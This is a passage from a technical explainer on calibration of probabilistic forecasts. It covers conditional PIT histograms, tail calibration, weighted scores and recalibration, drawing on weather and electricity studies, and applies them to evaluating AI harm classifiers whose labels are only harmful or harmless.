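P(z ≤ u, given Y > t) = u,

which is the uniform distribution. This holds for every F, so it also holds when cases with different forecasts are pooled. Forecasts with a high harm probability contribute more harmful cases to the histogram, but each forecast's values are uniform, so the mixture doesn't matter. In the simulation by Allen, Bhend and colleagues, the conditional histogram of the perfect forecaster was indeed flat, although it used exactly the same outcomes as the skewed one.

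The formula is undefined when a forecast gives no probability to values above t but the outcome is above t, because the denominator is zero. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) sets z to 1 in that case, so these cases accumulate at the right-hand edge.

### The outcome-weighted scores behind it

The idea of conditioning the forecast came from work on scores. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, wanted a score that considers only a chosen region of outcomes but still rewards honesty. They kept the weight w(y) that causes the forecaster's dilemma and changed the forecast to match. If the forecast has density p, their score is

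w(y) S(p_w, y), where p_w(y) = w(y)p(y) / ∫ w(z)p(z) dz.

When the outcomes are weighted, the conditioned density g_w is still the best input to S. But the score now computes g_w from the reported g, so the forecaster no longer has to distort the forecast. Honestly reporting g gives the lowest expected penalty.

Combining this with the CRPS gives the outcome-weighted CRPS. For a threshold weight, it drops the part of the forecast below t, rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1, and scores the result against outcomes above t. Allen, Bhend and colleagues put the same rescaled distribution into a PIT histogram. They called it the "weighted" PIT histogram in their 2022 preprint, *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, and the "conditional" PIT histogram in the final version.

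Proper weighted scores also resolve the dilemma in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. The conditional likelihood score applies the same rescaling to the logarithm of the forecast density. For outcomes above 1.64, the average penalty under this score was below 0.001 for the perfect forecaster, 0.002 for the long-run forecaster and 0.093 for the extremist. Two other proper weighted scores ranked the forecasters in the same order.

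In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling a correct forecast from an incorrect one. Holzmann and Klar reply that those simulations left out the situation where weighting is useful, which is when a forecast is good inside the region of interest but poor outside it. An ordinary score can rank such a forecast below another because of errors that don't matter to the user. For example, an operator who needs to know how bad the harmful outputs will be may not care whether the classifier can rank harmless ones by how close they came to the threshold.

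A score only compares forecasters, whatever weighting it uses. It doesn't show whether the better one is calibrated or in which direction it errs, so Allen, Bhend and colleagues wanted a histogram.

### Reading its shape

Values cluster near 1 when harmful outcomes were more severe than forecast, and near 0 when they were less severe. Allen, Bhend and colleagues illustrated both patterns with a million outcomes from a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces more extreme values. They compared three forecasters whose forecasts all had the correct mean and variance and differed only in shape. About 25,000 of the outcomes exceeded the threshold of 2.

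- The logistic forecaster used the correct shape, and the conditional histogram was flat.
- The normal forecaster gave too little probability to very high outcomes, so too many values of z were close to 1.
- The third forecaster used Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which gives too much probability to very high outcomes. Too many values were close to 0.

A U-shaped histogram can come from opposite errors in different cases. Suppose severity above the threshold follows an exponential distribution. If the classifier forecasts an average excess of 1 when the true average is 2, the top tenth of the histogram holds 32 per cent of the values and the bottom tenth holds 5 per cent. If it forecasts 2 when the true average is 1, the top tenth holds 1 per cent and the bottom tenth holds 19 per cent. If half of the harmful cases have the first error and half have the second, the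 top tenth holds 16 per cent and the bottom tenth holds 12 per cent, both above the 10 per cent expected from a calibrated classifier.

The size of the ensemble suggests how many bars to draw in a rank histogram, but nothing similar fixes the number in a conditional PIT histogram. As with ECE, the choice can change how well calibrated the forecasts look. Allen, Bhend and colleagues therefore recommend a cumulative plot, which they call a conditional PIT reliability diagram. For every u from 0 to 1, it shows the share of conditional PIT values that are no greater than u. A calibrated forecaster's curve follows the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The normal forecaster's curve lies below it, because there are too few low values, and the Student's t forecaster's curve lies above it. In the exponential example where severity is underestimated, only 29 per cent of values are below 0.5, so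 the curve's height is 0.29 at u = 0.5.

The method could in principle use a weight that rises gradually with severity instead of a threshold. Allen, Bhend and colleagues decided against this for two reasons, the first of which is technical. Outcomes above a threshold follow the true distribution restricted to values above it, so the analyst can compare them directly with the forecast restricted in the same way. With a gradual weight, the observed outcomes don't follow the weighted distribution, and the analyst has to find a variable that does. Counting each outcome in proportion to its weight would avoid this problem, by the same algebra as before.

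The second reason is harder to work around. A reviewer can observe the severity of harmful outputs, but a distribution in which an output of severity 4 counts twice as much as one of severity 2 doesn't correspond to any group of outputs. If its histogram slopes, the forecast may have the wrong proportion of mild to severe cases or the wrong shape among the severe ones, and the analyst can't tell which from the slope.

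### What the histogram cannot detect

Multiplying every probability that a forecast gives to outcomes above t by the same constant c also multiplies both F(y) − F(t) and 1 − F(t) by c, so z doesn't change. Two classifiers therefore have identical conditional PIT histograms if they agree on how severe the harm would be, even if one forecasts harm for 1 per cent of outputs and the other for 0.1 per cent.

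Holzmann and Klar found the same gap in their scores. Calculating the conditional likelihood score requires the forecast probability of the region, but the score doesn't depend on whether that probability is right. To remedy this, they added an ordinary score for whether the outcome falls in the region. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* censors the forecast instead of conditioning it. Censoring keeps the total probability outside the region and discards only how it is distributed there, so the score still depends on the probability of the region.

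The constant can also differ from output to output. Suppose the classifier in the three-group example also correctly forecasts the severity of each output given that it is harmful. The conditional PIT histogram of the 100 harmful outputs would then be flat apart from chance variation, even though the harm probabilities in groups A and C are wrong. Because the histogram tests only the severity forecast, Allen, Bhend and colleagues recommend always showing it next to an ordinary reliability diagram for the event that the threshold is exceeded. The reliability diagrams for their normal, logistic and Student's t forecasters were nearly the same, so the two checks measure different things.

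### The occurrence ratio and the combined ratio

Allen, Koh and colleagues split the forecast of a severe outcome into the same two parts. The probability that severity exceeds t by more than x is the probability that it exceeds t, multiplied by the probability that it goes on to exceed t + x:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x, given Y > t).

The occurrence ratio checks the first factor, with 1 − F(t) as the predicted harm probability. A value above 1 means that the forecasts were too low. The conditional PIT values check the second factor. The combined ratio puts both into one curve:

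R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with z ≤ u) / (sum of 1 − F(t) over all cases).

The numerator uses only harmful cases, but the denominator uses every case, which brings the harm probability back into the test. At u = 1 the numerator counts all the harmful cases, so the curve ends at the occurrence ratio. For a calibrated forecaster, the curve follows the diagonal from 0 to 1.

Suppose a classifier's probabilities sum to 100 expected harmful outputs. If 150 occur and their severities match the forecasts, the curve is a straight line that ends at 1.5. If 100 occur but they are more severe than forecast, the curve falls below the diagonal in the middle and returns to 1 at the end. The two errors can offset each other at a single point. If 125 harmful outputs occur and 40 per cent of them have z below 0.5, then R(0.5) = 50/100 = 0.5, which is the correct value, but the curve still ends at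 1.25. The curve follows the diagonal all the way only if both the occurrence ratio and the distribution of z are right.

A curve that lies entirely below the diagonal could mean there are too few harmful cases or too few low values of z. Allen, Koh and colleagues suggest plotting the two parts separately when this happens. If t is below every possible outcome, every case exceeds it, and the curve becomes the cumulative plot of the ordinary PIT values.

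### A correct occurrence ratio is not enough

A forecaster can have an occurrence ratio of 1 at every threshold even if its forecasts carry no information about which cases will be severe. Allen, Koh and colleagues prove this with a "misinformed" forecaster. Each outcome Y follows an exponential distribution with its own rate, Δ₁, so its mean is 1/Δ₁. The forecaster also predicts an exponential distribution, but with a rate Δ₂ drawn independently from the same gamma distribution as Δ₁. A harm classifier like this would get the spread of mean severities across outputs right but assign them to outputs at random.

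The average forecast probability of exceeding t equals the true share of outcomes above t, because the rates Δ₁ and Δ₂ have the same distribution. But outcomes above a high threshold come mostly from cases with a small Δ₁, where typical severity is large. The forecasts for those cases use Δ₂, which is no smaller than usual. These outcomes therefore exceed the threshold by far more than forecast, and the conditional PIT values are concentrated towards 1.

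In the simplest version, both rates come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the share of outcomes above t is 1/(1 + t). At t = 9, a tenth of outcomes exceed the threshold, and 16 per cent of their conditional PIT values are below 0.5, compared with half under calibration. At t = 99, one outcome in a hundred exceeds the threshold, and 3 per cent of the conditional PIT values are below 0.5. The share below any fixed level goes to zero as t grows.

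The occurrence ratio doesn't detect the misinformed forecaster's error in this example because it compares only totals. The reliability diagram that Allen, Bhend and colleagues recommend would make the error obvious, without any data on severity. The forecaster's probabilities are unrelated to the outcomes, so the observed frequency is the same at every predicted probability and the diagram would show a horizontal line.

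If a forecaster issues the same distribution in every case, an occurrence ratio that is right at all high thresholds is enough. The probability of exceeding t + x once t has been exceeded is P(Y > t + x)/P(Y > t), so if both probabilities are right, the forecast of severity is right too. When forecasts vary from case to case, their averages can be right at every threshold even though the individual forecasts are wrong.

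### Calibration in the tail

A policy usually sets the harm threshold, but the ratios above can be calculated for any threshold. Allen, Koh and colleagues call a forecaster tail calibrated if the combined ratio R(u) approaches u for every u as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome.

One reason for a separate definition is that scores can't test the far tail. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. Suppose severity follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a forecaster replaces 0.1 per cent of it with an exponential distribution with mean 10. The expected CRPS rises from 0.5 by less than 0.000004, yet the forecast assigns outcomes above 10 about nine times their true probability. Allen, Koh and colleagues show that using several scores at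 once doesn't solve the problem.

Their paper compares four kinds of calibration:

| Kind | Requirement | Which of the others it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among cases with the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast | All three |
| Probabilistic calibration | Over all cases, ordinary PIT values are uniform | None |
| Tail auto-calibration | Among cases with the same forecast, the combined ratio approaches the diagonal as t rises | Probabilistic tail calibration |
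| Probabilistic tail calibration | Over all cases, the combined ratio approaches the diagonal as t rises | None |

Auto-calibration is the definition of a calibrated harm probability applied to whole distributions. It is also the assumption in the proof of flatness that the outcomes follow F. The third row needs the technical condition that the ratios for different forecasts approach the diagonal at a common speed, so that no group lags behind indefinitely.

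An auto-calibrated forecaster is also calibrated conditionally, whatever threshold one chooses. Allen, Bhend and colleagues wrote that this holds for a calibrated forecaster, but it can fail for one who merely has a flat PIT histogram. A version of the unfocused forecaster is a counterexample. Outcomes y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides whether the forecast is spread evenly from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The ordinary PIT values are (y + 1)/2 for the first forecast and y/2 for the second. They fill the upper and lower halves of the range equally, so the histogram is flat.

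With the threshold now at 0.9, the first forecast gives the wrong total probability to outcomes between 0.9 and 1 but distributes it correctly within that range, so its conditional PIT values are uniform. The second forecast allows for outcomes up to 2, but none exceeds 1, so all its values are below 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. In a ten-bar histogram, the first bar holds 55 per cent of the values and each of the others holds 5 per cent. The occurrence ratio is also wrong, because the two forecasts give an outcome above 0.9 probabilities of 0.05 and 0.55, which average 0.3, while the true probability is 0.1.

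A forecast can also be calibrated in the tail but wrong elsewhere. In another of the paper's examples, a forecaster issues the same distribution every time. That distribution is exactly right for outcomes above 5, which make up 3.9 per cent of the total, so the forecaster is tail calibrated in both senses. But it gives no probability to outcomes below 1, which make up 59 per cent of the total. It is still a perfectly good forecast for someone interested only in the extremes.

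The last counterexample most resembles the three-group classifier. Outcomes follow an exponential distribution, and the forecaster always forecasts severity above a high threshold correctly. A coin toss decides whether the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold is 1.5 times the true value or half of it. These errors average out, so the combined ratio lies on the diagonal and the forecaster has probabilistic tail calibration. But among cases with the same forecast, the occurrence ratio is 2/3 or 2, and raising the threshold does not bring it closer to 1.

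To find such errors, Allen, Koh and colleagues group the cases using information that was available when the forecasts were made, and calculate the ratios in each group. They also summarize the results with the largest distance between a group's combined ratio and the diagonal, so that they don't need a separate plot for every group. In the three-group example, the overall occurrence ratio is 1, but grouping by harm probability gives occurrence ratios of 3, 1 and 0.44.

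## What conditional checks have found in weather and electricity forecasts

Forecasters have run these checks on real forecasts of heat, rain, electricity prices and wind. In all four studies, at least one model looked well calibrated over all cases but was wrong about the outcomes that matter most to its users.

### Heat and rain

Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) tested their conditional PIT histogram on forecasts of daily mean temperature at 149 Swiss weather stations. The data cover May to September of each year from 2014 to 2020, with about 150,000 forecasts for each lead time. The thresholds were 25 and 27 °C, which the Swiss weather service uses to define its heat warnings. Judging by how often each warning level occurred, 1.3 to 2.1 per cent of days reached 25 °C, or roughly 2,000 to 3,000 cases.

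The study compared three forecasts made three days ahead. The first was the weather service's own ensemble of 21 simulations. The second corrected this ensemble by fitting a normal distribution to its recent errors. The third, a baseline, was the distribution of each station's temperatures over the previous 45 days.

The ensemble's forecasts were too narrow. The correction largely fixed this and lowered the average CRPS from 1.07 to 0.92. But on hot days, the reliability diagrams showed that the corrected forecasts still predicted extreme heat too often, and the conditional histograms showed that they overstated its severity. Both errors were smaller than the ensemble's.

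The baseline had by far the worst CRPS, 2.37, but it scored best on the most extreme events, three-day spells at 27 °C or above, which made up 0.04 per cent of cases. On a proper score restricted to such spells, the baseline averaged 0.0007, the corrected forecasts 0.0011 and the ensemble 0.0041. The baseline hardly ever predicted extreme heat, so it was rarely penalised for false alarms. A classifier that gives every output a harm probability of zero gets a low ECE for much the same reason.

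In the rain study, Allen, Koh and colleagues used 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts from 2017 and 2018 for 112 stations in central Europe. Their thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm lie at about the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past rainfall, so about 2,400, 800 and 400 cases probably exceeded them. They corrected a 51-member ensemble with two models that both used the ensemble's mean and spread for each day and differed only in their family of distributions. One used a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statisticians developed for maxima such as the highest flood of the year.

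Both corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall, but above the thresholds the logistic model underestimated the probability of very heavy rain. In the upper tail of a logistic distribution, the probability of exceeding a given amount falls by nearly the same factor with each additional millimetre. It can fall more slowly in a GEV distribution, and the GEV model was close to calibrated in the tail, although it did not pass every statistical test.

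The logistic model still had the better average CRPS, by about 1 per cent, so anyone choosing between the two on that score would have picked the model with the wrong tail. The ordinary PIT check would not have shown the tail error either.

### Negative electricity prices

Electricity prices can fall below zero when generation exceeds demand. In Germany, this happened in 1.9 per cent of hours between 2015 and 2020. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, examined a neural network that forecasts the next day's prices. For each hour, it produces a four-parameter probability distribution that can be skewed or heavy-tailed. They tested it on data from 2019 and 2020, and 2020 alone had about 300 hours with negative prices.

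The calibration error is the sum of the squared gaps between the share of PIT values at or below 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 and the share expected from a calibrated forecaster. Over all hours the error was 0.0009, or a typical gap of 1 percentage point. For negative prices, calculated from conditional PIT values, it was 0.0611, or a typical gap of about 8 points. The network's forecasts put negative prices further below zero than they turned out to be.

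A small sample also produces gaps by chance, but not enough to explain this result. With n independent cases, a calibrated forecaster's error averages 1.65/n, or 0.0055 for 300 cases. The network's error was 11 times that. (Negative prices often come in runs of neighbouring hours, so the true margin is smaller.)

Quantile recalibration, the usual repair, was proposed by Kuleshov and others in 2018 and uses past PIT values to adjust a forecast's probabilities. If 15 per cent of past outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10 per cent quantile, that quantile is relabelled as the 15 per cent quantile in new forecasts. In this case, recalibration lowered the overall error slightly, to 0.0008, but raised the error for negative prices to 0.0636. The adjustment depends on PIT values from all hours, and about 98 per cent of those hours had non-negative prices.

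### Outcome-conditional recalibration

Wessel and Allen's alternative, outcome-conditional recalibration, applies the same relabelling separately to each range of outcomes and then corrects the probability of each range. It works as follows:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into intervals. For electricity these were negative prices and four ranges that each held a quarter of the non-negative prices.
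2. For the past outcomes in each interval, calculate the conditional PIT value z, with the interval in place of the range above the threshold.
3. For each interval, find T(u), the share of these values that are no greater than u. If a new forecast puts a share u of the interval's probability at or below some price, change that share to T(u).
4. Rescale the probabilities of the intervals. If a forecast gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, replace each p_g with c_g p_g / Σ c_j p_j. The constants c are the same for every forecast, and are chosen so that each interval's average new probability equals the share of past outcomes that fell there.

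Suppose a forecast gives a 4 per cent chance of a negative price and a 2 per cent chance of a price below −20 euros. Half of the forecast's negative part therefore lies below −20. If only a quarter of past negative prices fell in the lower half of their forecasts' negative part, T(0.5) is 0.25. Step 3 then reduces the chance of a price below −20 from 2 to 1 per cent, while the chance of a negative price stays at 4 per cent.

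The constants in step 4 have no direct formula, because changing one affects the probabilities of all the intervals. The method starts with every constant at 1, multiplies each by the observed share of its interval divided by the interval's current average probability, and repeats this until the constants settle.

Step 3 corrects the severity forecast, and step 4 corrects the probability of occurrence. The two steps don't interfere because z doesn't depend on an interval's total probability. The result is calibrated by construction in every interval of the data used for fitting, but its calibration on new data depends on the future resembling the past.

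The table compares the methods on 2019 and 2020. Each week, Wessel and Allen fitted them to the previous 182 days and applied them to the following week. The occurrence ratio is observed occurrences divided by expected occurrences, the inverse of the ratio they publish.

| Method | Error, all hours | Error, negative prices | Occurrence ratio, negative prices | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 1.06 | 2.65 |
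| Quantile recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 1.03 | 2.67 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande's method | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 0.88 | 2.78 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 0.95 | 2.70 |
| Outcome-conditional, then quantile | 0.0010 | 0.0082 | 0.96 | 2.71 |

Outcome-conditional recalibration cut the error for negative prices to 0.0051, about what chance alone would produce, but made the average CRPS 2 per cent worse. Almost all of the improvement was in predicting the severity of negative prices rather than their frequency. Negative prices occurred 6 per cent more often than predicted without recalibration, and 5 per cent less often than predicted with it. Some mismatch is expected, because the recalibration constants match the rate over the previous six months and negative prices were becoming more common over these years.

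Kuleshov and Deshpande's method aims for auto-calibration, which in theory implies calibration in every interval, but it doubled the error for negative prices. The method has to estimate how the errors vary from forecast to forecast, which requires modelling assumptions that may not hold for rare outcomes.

The pattern also appears outside electricity forecasting. Wessel and Allen tested the methods on ten standard data sets with between 768 and 45,730 cases, dividing the outcomes of each into five intervals. On data about superconductors, quantile recalibration of a linear model lowered the overall error from 0.0056 to 0.0004, but the average error within the intervals stayed at about 0.50. Outcome-conditional recalibration lowered that average to 0.0013. When Wessel and Allen fitted the methods to data held back from training, outcome-conditional recalibration had the lowest error within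 intervals in 18 of the 20 combinations of data set and model.

### What is left when the outcome is yes or no

Now suppose that an output is either harmful or harmless, with no severity scale. There are two intervals, and each contains a single outcome. Every forecast agrees on how the probability of harm is distributed among harmful outcomes, since there is only one, so step 3 has nothing to correct. Step 4 replaces each harm probability p with

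c p / (c p + 1 − p),

where c is the constant for "harmful" divided by the constant for "harmless". This multiplies the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), by the same number for every output. The number is chosen to make the average harm probability equal the harm rate.

In the three-group example, the average harm probability already equals the harm rate. Since the average rises whenever c rises, c = 1 is the only solution, and the method leaves the probabilities unchanged. No single value of c would correct both groups A and C, because the odds need to be multiplied by 3 in group A and by 0.42 in group C.

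The rescaling helps when all the odds are wrong by the same factor. That can happen if developers remove most of the harmless outputs from the training data and don't correct for it. Wessel and Allen take their proof that suitable constants exist from a 2015 paper on classifiers by Kull and Flach. The paper's title calls such an adjustment a "precursor to calibration". To repair the three-group classifier, developers would need a correction that varies with the predicted probability, and fitting one requires both harmful and harmless outputs.

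### Training models to be calibrated in the tail

Recalibration adjusts the forecasts of a finished model. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, changed how the model is trained instead. They forecast wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK stations, training on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and testing on the next 15 months. About 2.5 per cent of the training observations exceeded their main threshold of 12.5 metres per second.

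Three models for forecasting wind speed were compared: a linear model, a neural network and a generative network. The generative network produces 250 possible wind speeds instead of a formula for the distribution. When trained to minimise the CRPS, all three models were reasonably well calibrated overall, but none, including the two more flexible networks, was reliably calibrated for high winds.

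The problem also varied from one training run to the next. The researchers trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and distribution of PIT values, but above the threshold, some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly wrong.

To train for tail calibration, they added a penalty to the CRPS. An obvious candidate is the distance between the combined ratio and the diagonal, but there the two parts of a typical error partly cancel. A tail that is too light makes the occurrence ratio too high, which raises the curve, and leaves too few low values of z, which lowers it. Wessel and colleagues therefore used

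Q(u) = occurrence ratio × q(u),

where q(u) is the value that a share u of the conditional PIT values do not exceed. With a tail that is too light, both factors are too high, so the errors reinforce each other. In the earlier example with 125 harmful outputs where 100 were expected, the combined ratio at u = 0.5 looked perfect. If the median of z in that example is 0.6, Q(0.5) is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, well above the correct 0.5. The penalty is the average distance between Q(u) and u.

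They also tried adding a threshold-weighted CRPS, a proper score that depends only on the part of the forecast above the threshold. The table shows the changes from ordinary training when either addition had a weight of 5. Negative numbers are improvements, and the figures for the two networks are averages over 100 training runs.

| Model | Addition to the CRPS | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
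|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Linear model | Weighted score | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The 187 per cent increase is large partly because the linear model's overall miscalibration was small to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration deteriorated. For the neural network, the tail penalty made almost no difference on average. It helped the versions with the worst tail calibration and slightly harmed those that were already good. The weighted score offered a better trade-off for both networks, since it roughly halved tail miscalibration with almost no loss in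 overall calibration.

Optimising overall calibration can also worsen calibration in the tail. When the researchers penalised the neural network's overall miscalibration instead, overall miscalibration fell by 41 per cent, but tail miscalibration rose by 59 per cent.

The paper's 2025 preprint reports an experiment in which training rewarded a flat conditional PIT histogram and ignored the occurrence ratio. The conditional PIT values became more uniform because the networks moved large amounts of probability above the threshold. As in the forecaster's dilemma, the networks then strongly overpredicted high winds, and their CRPS and overall calibration deteriorated badly.

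### What carries over to harm classifiers

The warning about choosing models applies directly to harm classifiers. A good average score did not guarantee good forecasts of heavy rain or high wind, and there is no reason to expect a low ECE to guarantee good probabilities for harmful outputs. The result from the 100 training runs may also matter because companies retrain their classifiers, and a new version could have the same overall score but treat harmful outputs differently. However, the wind network had only two layers of 16 units, and a guard model built on a large language model may vary less or more between training runs.

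The methods carry over less well to harm probabilities, because weather and electricity forecasts are full distributions over a quantity that instruments measure. Much of the error that the conditional checks found was in the shape of those distributions. In the electricity study, the forecasts predicted the number of negative prices to within about 6 per cent but were seriously wrong about how negative the prices would be. A yes-or-no harm probability is a single number, so it can't have this kind of error. The closest parallel to a wrong harm probability is in the Swiss forecasts, which overpredicted how often extreme heat would occur. An ordinary reliability diagram revealed that error.

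The tail penalty is reduced in the same way as the recalibration method, because without severity it can penalise only the occurrence ratio. If z is filled in with random values between 0 and 1, the penalty becomes half the distance between the occurrence ratio and 1. That distance is zero in the three-group example, so the penalty would not lead training to correct either group.

Rare harm also leaves fewer cases to learn from. The weather and electricity studies had hundreds or thousands of events, mostly at rates of 1 to 3 per cent. Even so, Wessel and colleagues calculated their penalties over the whole training set, because estimates from small batches can be unstable. For ordinary training they used batches of 2,048 wind forecasts, each containing about 50 high winds. At a harm rate of 0.001, a batch of that size would contain about two harmful outputs.

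Finally, a weather station records cool days as well as hot ones, whatever the forecast was, but reviewers usually can't read every output, and they may use the classifier's scores to choose which ones to read. If they read only group C in the three-group example, they would find 28 harmful outputs where the classifier predicted 64, and conclude that its probabilities were too high. They would miss the 54 harmful outputs in group A, where the probabilities were too low.

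## What can be checked when harm is labelled only yes or no

When harm labels are yes or no, the conditional PIT histogram is flat whatever probabilities the classifier gave, so it cannot test those probabilities. A check on the harmful cases is still possible, but it also needs the predicted probabilities of all the other outputs.

### Why the conditional histogram is always flat

Write 0 for a harmless output and 1 for a harmful one, and set the threshold t at 0, so that "above the threshold" means harmful. A forecast with harm probability p then has F(0) = 1 − p and F(1) = 1. For a harmful output, the conditional PIT value is

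z = (F(1) − F(0)) / (1 − F(0)) = p/p = 1.

When harm is labelled only yes or no, conditioning a forecast on harm moves all of its probability to "harmful". This divides the classifier's original harm probability, p, by itself, so every harmful output gets the value 1, whether p was 0.0002 or 0.9.

The pile of values at 1 comes only from the jump in the cumulative probability, though it looks like a severe error. For forecasts with jumps, Allen, Koh and colleagues use the same remedy as before and draw a random point within the jump. The conditioned forecast jumps from 0 to 1 at "harmful", so the result is 0 + V(1 − 0) = V, where V is a random number between 0 and 1. The ordinary randomised PIT value of a harmful output is 1 − p + pV, and subtracting 1 − p and dividing by p also gives V. The histogram is therefore flat for any classifier, because it shows only random numbers.

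The one exception is when the classifier gave a harmful output a probability of exactly 0. The formula then becomes 0/0, which Allen, Koh and colleagues set to 1 by convention. A cluster of values at 1 in the randomised histogram would reveal only this error.

The outcome-weighted scores fail in the same way. They compare the conditioned forecast with the outcome, but here the conditioned forecast always gives harm a probability of 1 and is always right, so every classifier gets the same score. Only the extra score that Holzmann and Klar add for occurrence can distinguish between classifiers. Allen, Bhend and colleagues use the Brier score for this addition in their preprint, but their formula counts it only when the outcome does not exceed the threshold. With yes-or-no labels, the penalty is then p² for each harmless output and zero for each harmful one, so a classifier scores best by answering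 0 every time. The Brier score has to count for every output, which makes the total the ordinary Brier score.

### What the harmful cases show on their own

No other statistic can test calibration from the predictions for harmful cases alone. In the three-group example, reviewers found 54 harmful outputs with a predicted probability of 0.0002, 18 with 0.002 and 28 with 0.064. A perfectly calibrated classifier would produce the same list, on average, if it gave 0.0002 to 270,000 outputs, 0.002 to 9,000 and 0.064 to about 438. We can tell that this classifier is miscalibrated only because we know it gave those predictions to 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 outputs.

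It is tempting to use the average predicted probability among harmful cases instead, since a good classifier should give them high values. That average measures something else. In 1987 Murphy and Winkler proposed evaluating forecasts through the joint distribution of forecast and outcome, an approach that Gneiting and Ranjan extend to forecasts of whole distributions. For harm, the joint probability splits in two ways:

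P(prediction x and harm) = P(harm, given prediction x) × P(prediction x)

P(prediction x and harm) = P(prediction x, given harm) × P(harm).

Forecasters call the upper line the calibration–refinement factorisation. It contains the harm rate among outputs with prediction x, which is the quantity that defines calibration. The lower line is the likelihood–base rate factorisation. It contains the distribution of predictions among harmful cases. Comparing this with the distribution among harmless cases shows how well the classifier separates the two groups.

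In the three-group example, the predicted probability averages 0.018 among harmful outputs and 0.00098 among harmless ones. The classifier clearly discriminates between the two, although two of its three probabilities are wrong. Both calibrated alternatives from earlier would have lower averages among the harmful outputs, 0.0085 for the correct probabilities and 0.001 for the constant 0.001. So a high or low average among harmful outputs doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

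The two lines do become useful together. If the classifier is calibrated, P(harm, given prediction x) is x, and setting the lines equal gives

P(prediction x, given harm) = x × P(prediction x) / P(harm).

For a calibrated classifier, P(harm) is the average prediction, so we can use the predictions for all outputs to calculate the distribution of predictions that harmful cases should have. In the example, groups A, B and C should contribute 18, 18 and 64 per cent of the harmful cases, but they contribute 54, 18 and 28 per cent.

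### The harm-case comparison

The harm-case comparison applies this idea at every level of predicted probability. For each x from 0 to 1, it compares two numbers:

- N(x), the number of harmful cases with a predicted probability of at most x;
- S(x), the sum of all predicted probabilities that are at most x, over harmful and harmless outputs together.

| x | N(x), harmful cases found | S(x), harmful cases predicted |
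|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 54 | 18 |
| 0.002 | 72 | 36 |
| 0.064 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose an operator blocks every output with a harm probability above x. Then S(x) is the predicted number of harmful outputs released, and N(x) is the actual number. At the earlier cut-off of 0.01, S(x) was 36 and N(x) was 72.

The classifier is calibrated if and only if N(x) and S(x) are equal in expectation for every x. To prove this, write q(s) for the true harm rate among outputs with prediction s, and H for the distribution of the predictions. With n outputs, the expected difference is

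E[N(x) − S(x)] = n ∫ (q(s) − s) dH(s), for s from 0 to x inclusive.

If the classifier is calibrated, q(s) = s and the difference is zero. Conversely, suppose the difference is zero for every x. Subtracting the differences at any two values of x shows that the errors q(s) − s add up to zero over the interval between them. By the argument behind the equivalence theorem for PIT values, this is possible only if the classifier has zero chance of making a prediction that is too low or too high.

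Equality at x = 1 shows only that the occurrence ratio is 1. Equality at the other values of x rules out the cancelling that hid the errors in groups A and C.

The harm-case comparison is one of a family of checks. For any function h, the sum of h(p) over the harmful cases should on average equal the sum of p × h(p) over all outputs. The comparison sets h to 1 for predictions up to x and to 0 for predictions above x. The table shows three other choices of h for the example, with the typical chance variation for a calibrated classifier.

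| Summed over harmful cases | Expected if calibrated | Found | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| p | 4.14 | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| 1/p | 100,000 | 279,438 | 21,317 |

The row for p provides the missing benchmark for the average predicted probability. If the classifier were calibrated, the average among harmful cases would be about 4.14/100, or 0.041, instead of 0.018. But this check depends almost entirely on group C, which accounts for 4.10 of the 4.14. The error in group A changes the sum by less than 0.01.

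In the row for 1/p, the expected sum is the number of outputs, provided that none has a probability of exactly 0, so finding it requires no sum over the harmless outputs. An output with predicted probability p should be harmful with probability p, and it adds 1/p when it is, so it adds 1 on average. However, the variance is large, equal to the sum of 1/p − 1 over all outputs. Each harmful case in group A adds 5,000 and each one in group C adds about 16, so the error in group C changes the total by only 563, far less than the chance variation. A single harmful output with a predicted probability of one in a million would add a million.

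### Double PIT calibration

Statisticians arrived at the same comparison while looking for a PIT that doesn't use random numbers. Yang (2023), in *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, shows that in a small sample, the same data and the same correct model can give visibly different plots when only the random seed changes.

Yang starts from the cumulative probability F(Y) at the observed outcome, without spreading it over the jump. F(Y) isn't uniform for discrete outcomes, but the forecasts imply what its distribution should be. Transforming F(Y) by that distribution gives uniform values if the model is correct. The model needs at least one continuous input so that ties are rare.

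Resin and colleagues turn this into a definition. A forecaster is double PIT calibrated if, for every α strictly between 0 and 1, the proportion of cases in which F(Y) is at most α equals what it would be if the outcomes followed the forecasts.

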